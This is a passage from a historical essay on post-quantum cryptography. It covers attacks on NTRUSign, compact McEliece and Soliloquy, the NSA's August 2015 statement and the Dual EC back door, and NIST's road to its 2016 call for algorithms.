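Suppose a signer uses the lattice from the previous section and the document hashes to (10, 4). This point is about 4.86 times the short vector (2, 1) plus −0.29 times the short vector (−1, 3). Rounding the coefficients to 5 and 0 gives the lattice point (10, 5), at a distance of 1. Someone who has only (4, 9) and (5, 13) can round the same way, but gets (9, 1), which is more than three times as far away. A verifier accepts only signatures close enough to the document's point.

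The differences between signatures and documents leak the secret. Rounding changes each coordinate by at most one half, so every difference lies in a parallelogram whose sides are the short vectors. With enough signatures, an eavesdropper can plot the differences and see the parallelogram's outline. Real NTRUSign keys have 502 dimensions, which is too many to plot, but a computer can still find the outline.

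Nguyen and Regev (2006), in *Learning a Parallelepiped*, did this in two steps. They first used the spread of the differences to stretch the shape into something close to a cube. They then searched for the directions of the cube's edges by averaging the fourth powers of the points' positions along a given direction. This average is lowest in the directions of the edges and has no other low points, so a program can start in a random direction and keep adjusting it to lower the average until it reaches an edge. Undoing the stretching and rounding to whole numbers gives a secret vector, and in NTRUSign a single secret vector reveals the whole key.

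The attack on NTRUSign first needed 90,000 signatures. Then William Whyte, one of the scheme's designers, pointed out that the symmetry of NTRU lattices turns each signature into 251 usable points, which reduced the number needed to 400. The designers had known that signatures leaked information, but they had described no attack that needed fewer than 100 million signatures.

Whyte gave an overview of NTRUSign at Leuven on 25 May 2006, and Nguyen and Regev presented their attack on it at Eurocrypt days later. The attack worked against half of the parameter choices in a draft standard then before the IEEE. The other half added a small disturbance to each document's point before signing, and Nguyen and Regev left open whether that was enough. Ducas and Nguyen found that it was not in *Learning a Zonotope and More* (2012). They recovered the key of the version submitted to the IEEE in 2003 from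 8,000 signatures, and also broke a second repair.

The attacks on NTRUSign did not break NTRU encryption, because its users publish no signatures from which an attacker could learn the secret key. But NTRUSign's signatures had been short, at about 220 bytes. Those of SPHINCS, a hash-based scheme published three years after the second attack, took 41,000 bytes.

### Codes with too much structure

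McEliece's system has long withstood attacks, but that record applies only to the codes he chose, binary Goppa codes. Niederreiter's 1986 variant originally used Reed–Solomon codes, and two researchers broke that version in 1992. Barelli's *Security of Compact McEliece Scheme* (2017) lists several other replacements that failed, while binary Goppa codes still had no structural attack, meaning one that recovers the hidden code.

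In 2009 two groups proposed versions of McEliece with public keys of at most 20,000 bits (2.5 kilobytes). One used shifted rows, as the MDPC codes later did, and the other used a related pattern called dyadic. Gauthier Umana and Leander attacked both the same year in *Practical Key Recovery Attacks On Two McEliece Variants* (2009).

A second team, which included Ayoub Otmani, who had helped design the version with shifted rows, worked independently on an algebraic attack. In *Algebraic Cryptanalysis of McEliece Variants with Compact Keys*, Faugère, Otmani and colleagues (2010) observed that a McEliece public key always gives an attacker polynomial equations for the secret. For a code of length 1,024, these equations have 2,048 unknowns and degrees up to 50, and nobody knows how to solve them.

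The pattern that shortens the key also leaves fewer unknowns. In the version with shifted rows, the first secret value in each block determines all the others in it. For one proposed key with six blocks of 75 positions, the number of unknowns fell from 900 to 10. The team could then eliminate them with Gröbner bases, a standard method for solving polynomial equations by computer.

The attack recovered all seven proposed keys of this type in less than a tenth of a second each. Most of the dyadic keys took less than a second, including one designed for 256-bit security, and the slowest took about half an hour. Some dyadic keys resisted the attack because their equations left too many unknowns.

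Faugère, Otmani and colleagues (2014) later gave a general explanation, in *Structural Cryptanalysis of McEliece Schemes with Compact Keys*, of why the symmetry used to shrink keys also weakens them. If the symmetry makes a key p times smaller, an attacker can fold the code into one that is p times shorter and attack that. Much of the apparent saving had therefore come from using a smaller code. The attack was still impractical against some of the encryption parameters.

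The MDPC codes of 2013 came partly out of this episode. Two of their four designers, Misoczki and Barreto, had created the dyadic version, and a third, Tillich, had helped to break it.

### Soliloquy, a scheme its own designers broke

In 2007, CESG, the information-security arm of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, designed Soliloquy, a lattice scheme for exchanging keys. Its public keys had between 3,000 and 10,000 bits, according to The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive* (2014). Between 2010 and 2013, three of the agency's researchers developed a quantum attack on the scheme, and CESG abandoned it. CESG disclosed both the design and the attack in October 2014.

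The secret key in Soliloquy is a small element g of a number system, and the public key describes the lattice of all multiples of g. Many other elements generate the same lattice, but nearly all of them are much larger than g. The attack first finds any one of them and then shrinks it.

Numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers, show how the shrinking works. Let g be 1 + 2√2. Multiplying g twice by 1 + √2 gives 11 + 8√2, which generates the same lattice because multiplying by √2 − 1 undoes each step. An attacker who finds 11 + 8√2 can therefore multiply it by √2 − 1 to get 5 + 3√2, and again to get g. A third multiplication gives 3 − √2, which is larger than g, so the attacker stops at g. The number systems used for cryptography have hundreds of independent multipliers like 1 + √2, and finding the right combination is itself a lattice problem. But in the cyclotomic systems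 that Soliloquy and most compact lattice schemes use, mathematicians can write down a set of multipliers that makes this problem easy.

Finding the first generator quickly requires a quantum computer. An ordinary computer takes longer, though still far less time than trying every possibility would.

Specialists did not believe the shrinking step at first, because the agency's paper left out almost all the details. In *Soliloquy*, a post to a cryptanalysis mailing list, Bernstein (2015) admitted that he had dismissed the step as silly until Regev explained it to him. He also saw no relevant difference between the Soliloquy scheme and a homomorphic encryption scheme that Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published in 2010. GCHQ therefore had an attack on a published academic design for at least most of a year before outsiders learned of it. Other schemes with no published attack may also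 have been broken in secret.

Bernstein blamed the cyclotomic number systems and recommended others with fewer symmetries. Chris Peikert disagreed, comparing Soliloquy's keys to RSA keys made from two nearly equal primes. Factoring is hard in general, but anyone can factor 2,021 by looking near its square root, about 45, and finding 43 and 47. Soliloquy's lattices were weak in a similar way because each was certain to have a small generator.

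Peikert concluded that cryptographers should insist on proofs like the one for ring-LWE, which rule out accidentally weak keys. Soliloquy had no such proof, and the attack did not work against schemes that had one. He also thought it premature to call one number system safer than another for having "less structure", since structure is harmful only if it helps an attacker. His view was reassuring for ring-LWE schemes such as New Hope, but he acknowledged that a clever new idea could suddenly change the situation.

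### How much survival is worth

Designers learned from these attacks that repeating patterns were dangerous in algebraic codes and that signatures must not depend on the shape of the secret key. The attacks also made it hard to trust a repaired scheme based on the original's record. SFLASH was a repair of C\*, and the disturbances in NTRUSign were also a repair. Each repair blocked the attack its designers had in mind, but a different attack later broke it.

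The time that passed before a break varied a great deal:

| Design | Proposed | First break | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFE | 2006 | 2006 | Under 1 |
| Compact codes with shifted rows | 2009 | 2009 | Under 1 |
| NTRUSign, basic version | 2003 | 2006 | 3 |
| SFLASH | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |
| Reed–Solomon codes in McEliece's system | 1986 | 1992 | 6 |
| C\* | 1988 | 1995 | 7 |
| GGH signatures | 1997 | 2006 | 9 |
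| NTRUSign with one disturbance | 2003 | 2012 | 9 |

GGH was the 1997 design behind NTRUSign, and Nguyen and Regev's attack works on it too. It lasted nine years mainly because few people cared about it. Nguyen and Regev say it attracted little research until NTRUSign offered an efficient version. A scheme's age is therefore a poor measure of its security unless one also knows how many people were trying to break it. McEliece's original system had been scrutinized far more than the other candidates, with more than 30 papers on a single type of attack. Chen and colleagues judged that the post-quantum candidates as a whole had received far less scrutiny than the systems already in use.

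Isogeny-based encryption had received especially little scrutiny. David Jao and Luca De Feo introduced it in 2011, and its main attraction was small keys. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that is compatible with adding points. Two people start from the same public curve, and each follows a secret chain of isogenies and publishes the curve where it ends. Each then follows a matching chain from the other's curve, and both obtain the same key. An eavesdropper sees the starting curve and the two endpoints but has to find one of the secret chains to recover the key. Each person also publishes where their secret chain sends certain points, so that the other can follow the matching chain. In 2022, researchers used this extra information to break SIKE, a later version of the scheme.

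The isogeny scheme uses supersingular curves, which elliptic-curve cryptographers had learned to avoid in 1990 because discrete logarithms on them are easy to compute. That weakness doesn't affect this scheme, which doesn't rely on discrete logarithms, and in 2016 nobody knew of a quantum attack on the isogeny problem comparable to Shor's. But Chen and colleagues wrote that there had not been enough analysis for much confidence in the scheme's security. It was then five years old, and most of the designs in the table had lasted longer than that before someone broke them.

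## The NSA's statement of August 2015

The NSA breaks foreign codes and sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, the computers that handle classified information and military and intelligence work. In August 2015 it announced that these systems would move to quantum-resistant algorithms. This surprised cryptographers mainly because the agency had urged people to adopt elliptic curves for twenty years and now advised those who hadn't switched not to spend money on doing so.

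### Elliptic curves and Suite B

The NSA first took a clear public position on elliptic curves in December 1995, at a meeting of the American National Standards Institute. Supporters of RSA were telling the committee that elliptic curves were untested and relied on esoteric mathematics. NSA representatives normally said almost nothing at such meetings. But according to Koblitz and Menezes, this one left the room to make a phone call, then came back and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for communications among all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. The committee then approved the standards.

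Around 1997 NSA mathematicians generated elliptic curves that NIST later recommended for government use, and in 2003 the NSA paid the Canadian company Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents. In 2005 it posted *The Case for Elliptic Curve Cryptography* on its website and announced Suite B, a list of public algorithms for protecting government information. The list contained AES, the SHA family of hash functions, and elliptic-curve methods for signatures and key exchange, but not RSA. The 256-bit curve P-256 was enough for Secret information, while Top Secret information required the 384-bit curve P-384.

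Until then the NSA had mostly relied on secret algorithms in special hardware. *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that Congress tired of paying for custom-built systems and wanted the Defense Department to buy ordinary commercial products. The NSA therefore needed companies to build its chosen algorithms into those products, and many were slow to do so. Nextgov's *NSA posts notice about faster, lighter crypto* (2005) said the modernization program behind Suite B was proceeding "with little fanfare".

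By 2010 so few agencies and companies had switched to Suite B's elliptic curves that the NSA temporarily allowed 2,048-bit RSA for information up to Secret. Government policy still required new commercial products for national security systems to use the curves by October 2015. Outside government, the companies that issue website certificates saw little reason to switch from RSA signatures.

### The Dual EC back door

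Programs that create keys need random numbers. Dual EC, one of four random number generators that NIST had standardized, was based on elliptic curves. It kept a secret number r and used two public points, P and Q. Multiplying Q by r gave the output, and multiplying P by r gave the next secret.

Suppose that whoever chose the points set Q equal to 5P and kept the 5 secret. If r is 7, the output comes from 7Q, which is 35P. Dividing this by 5 gives 7P, which lets that person compute the next secret and all the generator's later output. Anyone who doesn't know the 5 would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem. The real generator uses enormous numbers and trims its output slightly, but an attacker can guess the missing bits.

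The standard included a fixed pair of points and did not explain where they came from. Users could generate their own, but a product needed the NSA's pair to pass government certification. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger in 2007. Few people worried, because the generator was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives and hardly anyone seemed likely to use it.

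In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had put the back door in Dual EC. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its toolkits. Green noted on Cryptography Engineering that some members of the standards committee had reason to suspect a back door much earlier, since a Certicom patent application described the technique. According to *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, a critical commentary on government records, Snowden's leak also revealed a budget of a quarter of a billion dollars a year for making commercial technology easier to spy on. NIST withdrew the generator and promised to improve its procedures.

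The trap in Dual EC did not rely on any weakness in elliptic curves. Pomcor's *NSA's FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B* points out that someone could build the same trap in any setting where discrete logarithms are hard. Yet people became suspicious of everything the NSA had promoted. At a NIST workshop in 2015, an engineer from the security company Symantec gave distrust of the Suite B curves, "especially in Europe", as one reason for weak demand for elliptic-curve certificates. Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves, but many cryptographers began to propose new curves. The NSA took no active part in those discussions.

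### The text and its revision

The NSA made its announcement on 11 August 2015 by changing its Suite B web page. Three days later, a mailing-list post, *NSA has just recommended that Quantum is a threat* (ianG, 2015), quoted the main passage. In it, the Information Assurance Directorate, the agency's defensive arm, wrote that it "recognizes that there will be a move, in the not distant future", to quantum-resistant algorithms.

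Many people asked for clarification, and by 19 August the agency had posted a revised version, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*. The directorate now committed to a transition it had previously only predicted, writing that it "will initiate a transition" in "the not too distant future", a slightly vaguer date than before. The passage on elliptic curves had also become more negative. The directorate had first written that progress in quantum computing required "a re-evaluation of our cryptographic strategy", but now wrote that elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped".

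Both versions advised vendors and agencies that had not yet moved to Suite B against "making a significant expenditure to do so at this point" and recommended that they prepare for the quantum-resistant algorithms instead. The NSA thanked those who had already moved and did not ask anyone to stop using elliptic curves. For elliptic-curve cryptography, it still preferred the Suite B standards to newer proposals.

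For the years until new algorithms were ready, the agency published an interim list:

| Purpose | Before, up to Secret | Before, Top Secret | Interim list, all levels | Bits of security, ordinary attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | AES-128 | AES-256 | AES-256 | 256 |
| Hashing | SHA-256 | SHA-384 | SHA-384 | 192 |
| Elliptic-curve key exchange and signatures | P-256 | P-384 | P-384 | 192 |
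| RSA | 2,048 bits | Not allowed | 3,072 bits or more | 128 |
| Diffie–Hellman | 2,048 bits | Not allowed | 3,072 bits or more | 128 |

The NSA kept its rules for elliptic curves at Top Secret level and dropped the lower level. It also approved RSA, which it had been about to phase out, for Top Secret information. Large unclassified key-management systems could keep using 2,048-bit RSA for the time being. A large quantum computer would break every public-key method on the list, so the list did not solve the problem that the NSA gave as its reason for acting.

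The NSA gave separate advice to people with classified information that had to stay secret for a long time. Those who relied on layers of commercial products should immediately start adding a quantum-resistant layer, using large symmetric keys that both ends already held. For example, a courier might deliver a long random key to two offices, whose network equipment would mix it into the key for each connection. An eavesdropper with a quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman exchange but would still lack the delivered key. For virtual private networks, the NSA recommended the older version of the IKE protocol, because the newer one used the delivered key only to check identities, not to help create the encryption keys.

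This method needs no new mathematics, but someone has to deliver the keys, which is the problem public-key cryptography was invented to solve. A thousand offices that all want to talk privately to one another need 499,500 keys. The method was practical for a few important links between government sites, but not for the web.

### What the NSA left out

The agency set no dates for the transition until 2022, when it announced a new suite of algorithms. According to a timeline published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, new equipment for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 2027, twelve years after the statement.

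The statement also did not name a quantum-resistant public-key algorithm. In its later *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*, the NSA advised against using any algorithm that was not yet a standard. PQCRYPTO had given users with long-lived secrets the opposite advice about public-key encryption, recommending that they use McEliece's system. The NSA expected researchers to agree on algorithms "within a few years" and hoped that products would be widely available within a decade.

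There was no news of a quantum breakthrough either. The Snowden documents showed that the NSA's work on quantum computers was part of a program costing $79.7 million, a small fraction of the agency's budget. Koblitz and Menezes reasoned that the NSA would have spent far more if it were close to building a practical machine or feared that a rival was. The NSA wrote in its FAQ that it did not know "if or when" a large enough quantum computer would exist.

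The NSA had reason to act even without knowing when a practical quantum computer would be built. By its own figures, a new algorithm often takes 20 years to reach all national security systems, and the information in them often has to stay secret for 30. That makes x + y in Mosca's inequality 50 years, so the NSA was already late even by Schneier's old guess of 30 to 40 years for a practical quantum computer. Equipment also stays in service for 30 years or more, so a radio bought in 2015 could still be sending messages in 2045 that must stay secret until 2075. The agency's published reasons explain why it wanted to move, but not why it announced the move in August 2015.

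### The explanations that Koblitz and Menezes weighed

Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes, another leading specialist in it, examined the rumours in October 2015. They warned that their article was not an academic paper and that some of their sources wished to remain anonymous. They rejected the idea that the NSA's statement was careless. They argued that a committee discusses every sentence of such a statement, and that the NSA had changed nothing important when asked to clarify it.

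Many people suspected that the NSA had found a way to break elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Green found this the most intriguing possibility, because the agency had dropped P-256. The best known attack on a curve with n points takes about √n steps, which gives P-256 its 128 bits of security. If the NSA had a method that took only about ∛n steps, P-256 would have about 85 bits and P-384 would have 128. There was a precedent in 1995, when the NSA changed one of its own hash functions without saying why. A decade later, outsiders found an attack that worked only on the old version.

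Jon Callas, a security engineer, suspected that the curves were weak. In *NSA looking for quantum-computing resistant encryption* (Callas, 2015), he wondered whether the agency's mathematicians had finally told their colleagues about "the break they've been sitting on". The NSA had made the curves by hashing seeds it chose, so it could have tried seeds until one gave a weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if the NSA could test 2^48 seeds, about 2^209 of the roughly 2^257 possible curves would have to be weak for this to work. Nobody outside the agency had noticed a class of weak curves that large since 1997. Bernstein and Lange later pointed out a method that needs far fewer weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes estimated that it would take 2^86 operations or more, which was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997.

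They also doubted that the agency would approve curves for Top Secret information if it knew how to break them, since foreign mathematicians might find the same weakness. Dual EC had carried less of that risk for the NSA, because nobody else could use the back door without the secret number. According to the FAQ, the NSA dropped P-256 for practical reasons: devices had become fast enough for the larger curve, and some vendors were building only the smaller sizes, which their customers then wanted to use for Top Secret information.

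Another theory was that the NSA could break post-quantum schemes and wanted everyone to adopt them quickly. These schemes were complicated and their parameters hard to choose, so a hurried standard might contain mistakes that the agency could exploit. Koblitz and Menezes replied that the NSA's lead did not seem to extend to mathematical attacks on basic algorithms, and that Russian and Chinese cryptographers would soon find whatever the NSA had found. GCHQ's attack on Soliloquy is a partial counterexample, since GCHQ kept it secret for most of a year. But a standard has to protect secrets for decades, so a lead of a year or two would be a poor reason to impose a weak standard on the US government.

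Others thought the NSA might be able to break RSA and want to keep people using it. Factoring methods had improved greatly, while nobody had made significant progress against random elliptic curves like P-384 in three decades. The interim list also looked odd because it accepted RSA keys much weaker than P-384. On this theory, the NSA could steer its own suppliers towards P-384 and hope that everyone else stayed with RSA. However, the agency had just approved 3,072-bit RSA for US Top Secret information. It explained in the FAQ that it had chosen that size to allow for the limits of old equipment.

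Another possible reason was RSA's longer keys. Quantum computers should break them somewhat later than elliptic-curve keys, and the NSA might have expected the gap to be large. But a head of research at a large corporation told Koblitz and Menezes that once a machine can break P-384, breaking RSA is "just a matter of money". In the FAQ, the NSA listed RSA among the algorithms vulnerable to quantum computers.

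The most elaborate theory was that if quantum computers turned out to be possible but hugely expensive, the NSA might want to lure Russia and China into wasting money on them, as the United States had drawn the Soviet Union into an arms race it couldn't afford during the Cold War. Symmetric keys would meanwhile protect America's most valuable secrets. Koblitz and Menezes gave reasoning for this theory but no evidence, and such a plan would also have put American companies through an expensive migration.

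### Small budgets, a deadline and surprised colleagues

When a corporate vendor asked about the statement, an NSA official answered that the agency had been thinking mainly of government users. The official explained that some agencies with small security budgets had been slow to adopt elliptic curves, and that if they paid for that upgrade now, they would have no money left for the upgrade to post-quantum cryptography. Koblitz and Menezes could not say whether this made sense for government, but they thought it made no sense for companies, whose security budget this year is unrelated to their budget in 15 years. They also asked why the NSA had addressed the general public if its advice was only for government.

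They did not mention the October 2015 deadline, which makes the official's answer much more convincing. *CNSS Issues Memo on Shift to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (Young, 2015) reproduced part of the official memorandum behind the announcement. The memorandum's stated purpose was to avoid "two major transitions in a relatively short timeframe". On 21 October, a day after the date on Koblitz and Menezes's paper, two NSA officials and Lily Chen of NIST presented their plans to a federal advisory board, according to NIST's agenda (2015). According to the minutes, the NSA acted abruptly because of the deadline, and because some of its partners would otherwise have dutifully gone ahead with the move to elliptic curves.

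The FAQ followed early in 2016, and Schneier (2016) shared it on 2 February in *More Details on the NSA Switching to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*. In the FAQ, the NSA gave three reasons for the timing: steady progress in quantum computing, many more proposed algorithms than five years earlier, and the October deadline. The NSA said it had used its public website to reach as many operators and suppliers of national security systems as possible.

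Koblitz and Menezes suggested a more political explanation. After Dual EC, people would distrust anything further that the NSA wrote about elliptic curves, so the agency may have wanted to stop promoting them and start afresh. Koblitz and Menezes based this mainly on how the agency released the statement. Large contractors normally got advance notice but received none this time. NIST "were not asked about it", despite already working on the subject, and even researchers in the NSA's own Information Assurance Directorate were surprised. Koblitz and Menezes inferred that the main considerations might not have been technical.

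They named no source for this report. If it is right, it also weakens their argument that the statement was not carelessly worded, because that argument assumed a committee had weighed every word. Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist whose message Callas answered, had seen while working with government departments how one manager with a fixation can skew a policy. An agency rushing to meet a deadline might also skip the usual consultations.

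The deadline is the best-documented explanation for the timing, since the NSA gave much the same account in August, in October and in the FAQ. All of that evidence comes from the agency itself, though, and doesn't rule out that it also wanted to abandon a damaged brand. Pomcor added that cynics might see a third motive, since acting two months early spared the NSA the embarrassment of missing its own deadline.

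### How the statement worked on others

The NSA's August 2015 statement showed companies that post-quantum cryptography would have a very large customer. In July, an engineer at a network equipment company who asked for money to test post-quantum key exchange would have had no good answer when her manager asked who was going to buy it. A month later, she could name the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Shor's algorithm was already 21 years old, and in that month no one had built a larger quantum computer or made the candidate schemes safer.

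Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, described this effect in Ars Technica's *NSA preps quantum resistant algorithms to head off crypto apocalypse*. She wrote that companies that want to sell to the government would have to implement the new algorithms, which would probably then spread widely. Companies rarely want to maintain separate cryptography for government and private customers. The NSA later confirmed in its FAQ that it would require certified implementations once standards existed. It also told developers to expect much larger public keys, which companies could plan for before anyone had chosen an algorithm.

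Vendors quickly passed on the news. On 28 August, Gene Carter of Security Innovation, the company that owned NTRU, quoted the statement in a trade blog post, *NSA Acknowledges Quantum Computing Threat* (Carter, 2015). wolfSSL described the plan to users of its encryption library in *NSA Begins Transition to Recommending Quantum Resistant Algorithms*. Both companies could now cite the NSA instead of having to persuade customers themselves that quantum computers were a threat.

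The statement also changed what people believed about quantum computers, with less justification. Schneier gave up his forecast because the NSA was "acting like practical quantum computers will exist long before then", although he thought it unlikely that the agency was close to a working prototype and knew that its research budget was small. But an organization that has to protect secrets for 30 years would act the same way if it expected practical quantum computers in 2050 or merely couldn't rule them out. The agency had published no forecast of its own, and Koblitz and Menezes doubted that it had better experts than the ones industry consulted.

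In a later Silicon UK interview, *NSA Says New Encryption Standards Needed To Resist Quantum Computing*, the NSA's Neal Ziring argued that even companies without such long-lived secrets should prepare, because the industry and the markets were moving toward quantum-resistant encryption. This was a sound commercial reason by then, though the NSA had helped to cause that move.

Organizations could also cite the NSA's authority to justify doing nothing. Koblitz and Menezes expected certificate issuers to use the statement as another excuse not to support elliptic-curve signatures, and companies in general to welcome a reason to postpone upgrades. Green pointed out that some firms would now stay with RSA and never move to elliptic curves.

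## How NIST reached its 2016 call for algorithms

In August 2015 the NSA advised its suppliers to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms, although no standards body had chosen any yet. Sixteen months later, NIST asked researchers to submit candidates. NIST named the NSA's announcement among its reasons, but NIST's staff had been studying the subject for years, and the two agencies had discussed it since at least 2013.

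### NIST's work before August 2015

In 2009, NIST researchers Ray Perlner and David Cooper published a survey of quantum-resistant public-key systems, partly for designers of internet protocols, who might one day have to accommodate larger keys. From 2012, a group at NIST held seminars on the subject every two weeks. The group did not rush to favour particular systems, and a set of slides on isogeny-based encryption from January 2013 concludes "wait and see".

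An NSA write-up on post-quantum cryptography came up when NIST and the NSA met on 27 August 2013. About ten days later, the *New York Times* reported on the back door in Dual EC, and working with the NSA became an embarrassment for NIST. The group continued its work, and in March 2014 it presented to the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which advises the US government. In October, Lily Chen spoke at ETSI's workshop on quantum-safe cryptography.

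NIST held its own workshop on 2 and 3 April 2015, immediately after a major academic conference on public-key cryptography, so that researchers could attend both. More than 140 people came. In the announcement, preserved as *workshop on cybersecurity in post* (2015), NIST proposed to discuss post-quantum cryptography and "its potential future standardization". NIST was therefore openly considering a standard four months before the NSA's statement, but had not promised one.

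### From the NSA's statement to Fukuoka

The earliest known draft of the call contains comments dated 18 November 2015, three months after the NSA's statement. A list of topics for the call has comments from the following week. The advisory board had heard from both agencies in October, but its chair drafted a letter in January 2016 saying that not enough was known to lay out a plan for quantum resistance, and urging the government to create a strategy for developing one. NIST's director replied in March that the agency's computer security division had decided in 2015 to begin standardization.

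NIST released a draft of its report on post-quantum cryptography in February 2016. Later that month, NIST mathematician Dustin Moody presented the agency's plan to call for algorithms at the Fukuoka conference. NIST (2016) announced the final report on 28 April.

In the report, Chen and colleagues compared the quantum threat with the slower one from ordinary computers. They assumed that a billion dollars could break about 90 bits of security in 2016 and that cheaper hardware would add one bit every 18 months. At that rate, the same money could break 112 bits, the strength of 2,048-bit RSA, after 33 years, around 2049. Mariantoni estimated that a quantum computer at the same price could break keys of nearly that size by 2030. An agency that only switched to longer RSA keys would therefore remain exposed to a quantum attack that might come almost 20 years before the ordinary one. The report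 advised agencies to be ready to move away from RSA and elliptic curves as early as 2026.

NIST's reasons for starting in 2016 were partly social. Chen and colleagues wrote that interest in the field had recently increased because of progress in quantum hardware and the NSA's announcement. They saw a chance to engage researchers that "may not come again before practical quantum computing is truly imminent". NIST's own team was small, and its slides for Fukuoka included an appeal for postdocs and guest researchers. Most of the cryptanalysis would have to come from outsiders, who choose what to work on.

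The NSA's statement probably led NIST to issue its call earlier. In April 2015 a standard was still a topic for discussion, and by November NIST's staff were commenting on a draft call. The statement was the most conspicuous event between those dates, and NIST said that it mattered. But it did not start the project. NIST had already spent six years learning about the candidates, the European grants and the ETSI workshops were under way, and the hardware results that NIST cited dated from 2014. Without the statement, NIST would probably have issued a similar call somewhat later, and perhaps fewer people would have answered it.

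NIST also influenced the NSA. In the text that ianG copied in August 2015, the NSA wrote that it was working with standards bodies towards algorithms "developed in an open and transparent manner". The NSA could point its suppliers to future public standards more easily because NIST had already begun to explore them. NIST's report is not entirely independent evidence about the NSA's importance, since NSA employees had commented on a draft in January 2016.

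### The precedents of AES and SHA-3

NIST modelled the call on two earlier contests, which it had held partly because an older method of making standards had failed. In 1968 its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, asked the NSA for help with an encryption standard. In *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), a post on his cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein recounts how the NSA persuaded the cipher's designer at IBM to limit the key to 56 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated in the 1970s that a $20 million machine could try all the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built one for $250,000 that found a key within days.

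NIST chose AES, the replacement for DES, through a public competition. It asked for ciphers in 1997, published the entries and invited everyone to attack them. It selected Rijndael, designed by two Belgian cryptographers, and choosing a foreign cipher made the process considerably more credible. NIST repeated the procedure for the hash function SHA-3.

| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum call |
|---|---|---|---|
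| Final call | September 1997 | November 2007 | December 2016 |
| Deadline for submissions | June 1998 | October 2008 | November 2017 |
| Submissions received | 21 | 64 | 82 |
| Accepted as complete | 15 | 51 | 69 |
| What NIST wanted | One cipher | One family of hash functions | Encryption, key exchange and signatures |
| Outcome | One winner, in 2000 | One winner, in 2012 | Planned: several standards after 3 to 5 years of scrutiny |

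In August 2016 NIST's *Request for Comments on Post-Quantum Cryptography Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* described the new process as similar to the ones for SHA-3 and AES. Yet Chen and colleagues had written in April that "this is not a competition". They hoped that several algorithms would prove to be good choices, and they saw NIST's job as managing a process of reaching consensus. They compared this part of the plan to how NIST approves modes of operation, which are methods for applying a block cipher to long messages. Several modes can become standards, and new ones can be proposed later.

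NIST had good technical reasons to avoid naming a single winner. All the AES candidates encrypted blocks of the same size with keys of the same lengths, so engineers could swap one for another and compare their speeds. But McEliece keys are hundreds of times larger than lattice keys, while McEliece has a much longer history of surviving attacks, and there is no way to measure how much extra key size that history justifies. In early 2016, a member of NIST's team commented on the Fukuoka slides that every candidate had some disadvantage, so consensus on the best one might be impossible, and that NIST should look for something "well rounded" that met everyone's minimum requirements. In the final call, NIST added that scientists still understood too little about the power of quantum computers.

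Some people at NIST thought the distinction meant little. Andrew Regenscheid, who reviewed the draft report, said the role it described was "pretty much the same thing we do in competitions". Moody himself called the project a "quasi-competition" in an email to the team after Fukuoka.

The label had practical consequences. An internal email of 16 February 2016 asked whether NIST had to publish the call in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It gave three reasons not to: the process was not a competition, approval would take "painfully long", and NIST might want to change the rules halfway through. NIST published both the draft and the final call there anyway. Bernstein complains that NIST later departed from the published criteria without similar notice.

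Anyone who entered the SHA-3 competition had to promise a royalty-free licence if their design won. In February 2016, NIST's team planned to copy this rule, and the Fukuoka slides required submissions to be free of intellectual property claims. The final call instead required submitters to disclose their patents and licensing terms, though NIST strongly preferred free use. The internal discussion suggests a reason for the change. One participant doubted that the stricter rule would bring in acceptable algorithms and suggested looking at existing patents, such as those on NTRU.

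### What submitters had to supply

NIST published the draft criteria on 2 August 2016, allowed 45 days for comments, and asked people not to send in algorithms yet. It then posted the comments and a summary of its changes. The final notice, *Announcing Request for Nominations for Public-Key Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* (Federal Register, 2016), appeared on 20 December and invited anyone to submit algorithms by 30 November 2017. The new algorithms were to "augment" the existing standards for signatures and key establishment, so NIST was not yet withdrawing RSA or elliptic curves.

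NIST required each team to write a full specification of its cryptosystem, explain the design choices, estimate the scheme's security, and describe the known attacks and how much computation they would take. Each team also had to provide two C programs, one written for clarity and one for speed, with test values that let other programmers check their own versions. Teams had to send signed patent statements on paper. If a team submitted by the end of September, NIST would tell it what was missing in time to fix it.

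Because all the programs had to use the same commands, outsiders could test every candidate with the same tools. Lange had publicly suggested that NIST align these commands with SUPERCOP, benchmarking software that researchers already used. Moody's team discussed the idea in February 2016.

Security came first among the evaluation criteria. An encryption scheme for general use had to stay secure even if an attacker could get 2^64 ciphertexts of their choice decrypted. The first version of New Hope would not have qualified because it was safe only with a new key for each connection, but NIST also accepted schemes with weaker guarantees for that use. A signature scheme had to stay secure after signing 2^64 documents, more than the 2^50 that SPHINCS-256 was designed for.

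NIST's second criterion was cost, which covered the sizes of keys, ciphertexts and signatures, the speed of key generation and other operations, and how often decryption fails. NIST also considered how simple and flexible a scheme was, and how well it resisted side-channel attacks and careless use.

The call left out XMSS and similar signatures that require the signer to keep count, because they did not fit the standard commands. NIST planned to handle them separately with other standards bodies. Chen and colleagues had written that hash-based signatures were understood well enough to be standardized within a few years, at least for signing software. In another internal email from February 2016, someone had asked whether NIST should go ahead with them at once.

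### Security levels tied to AES and SHA

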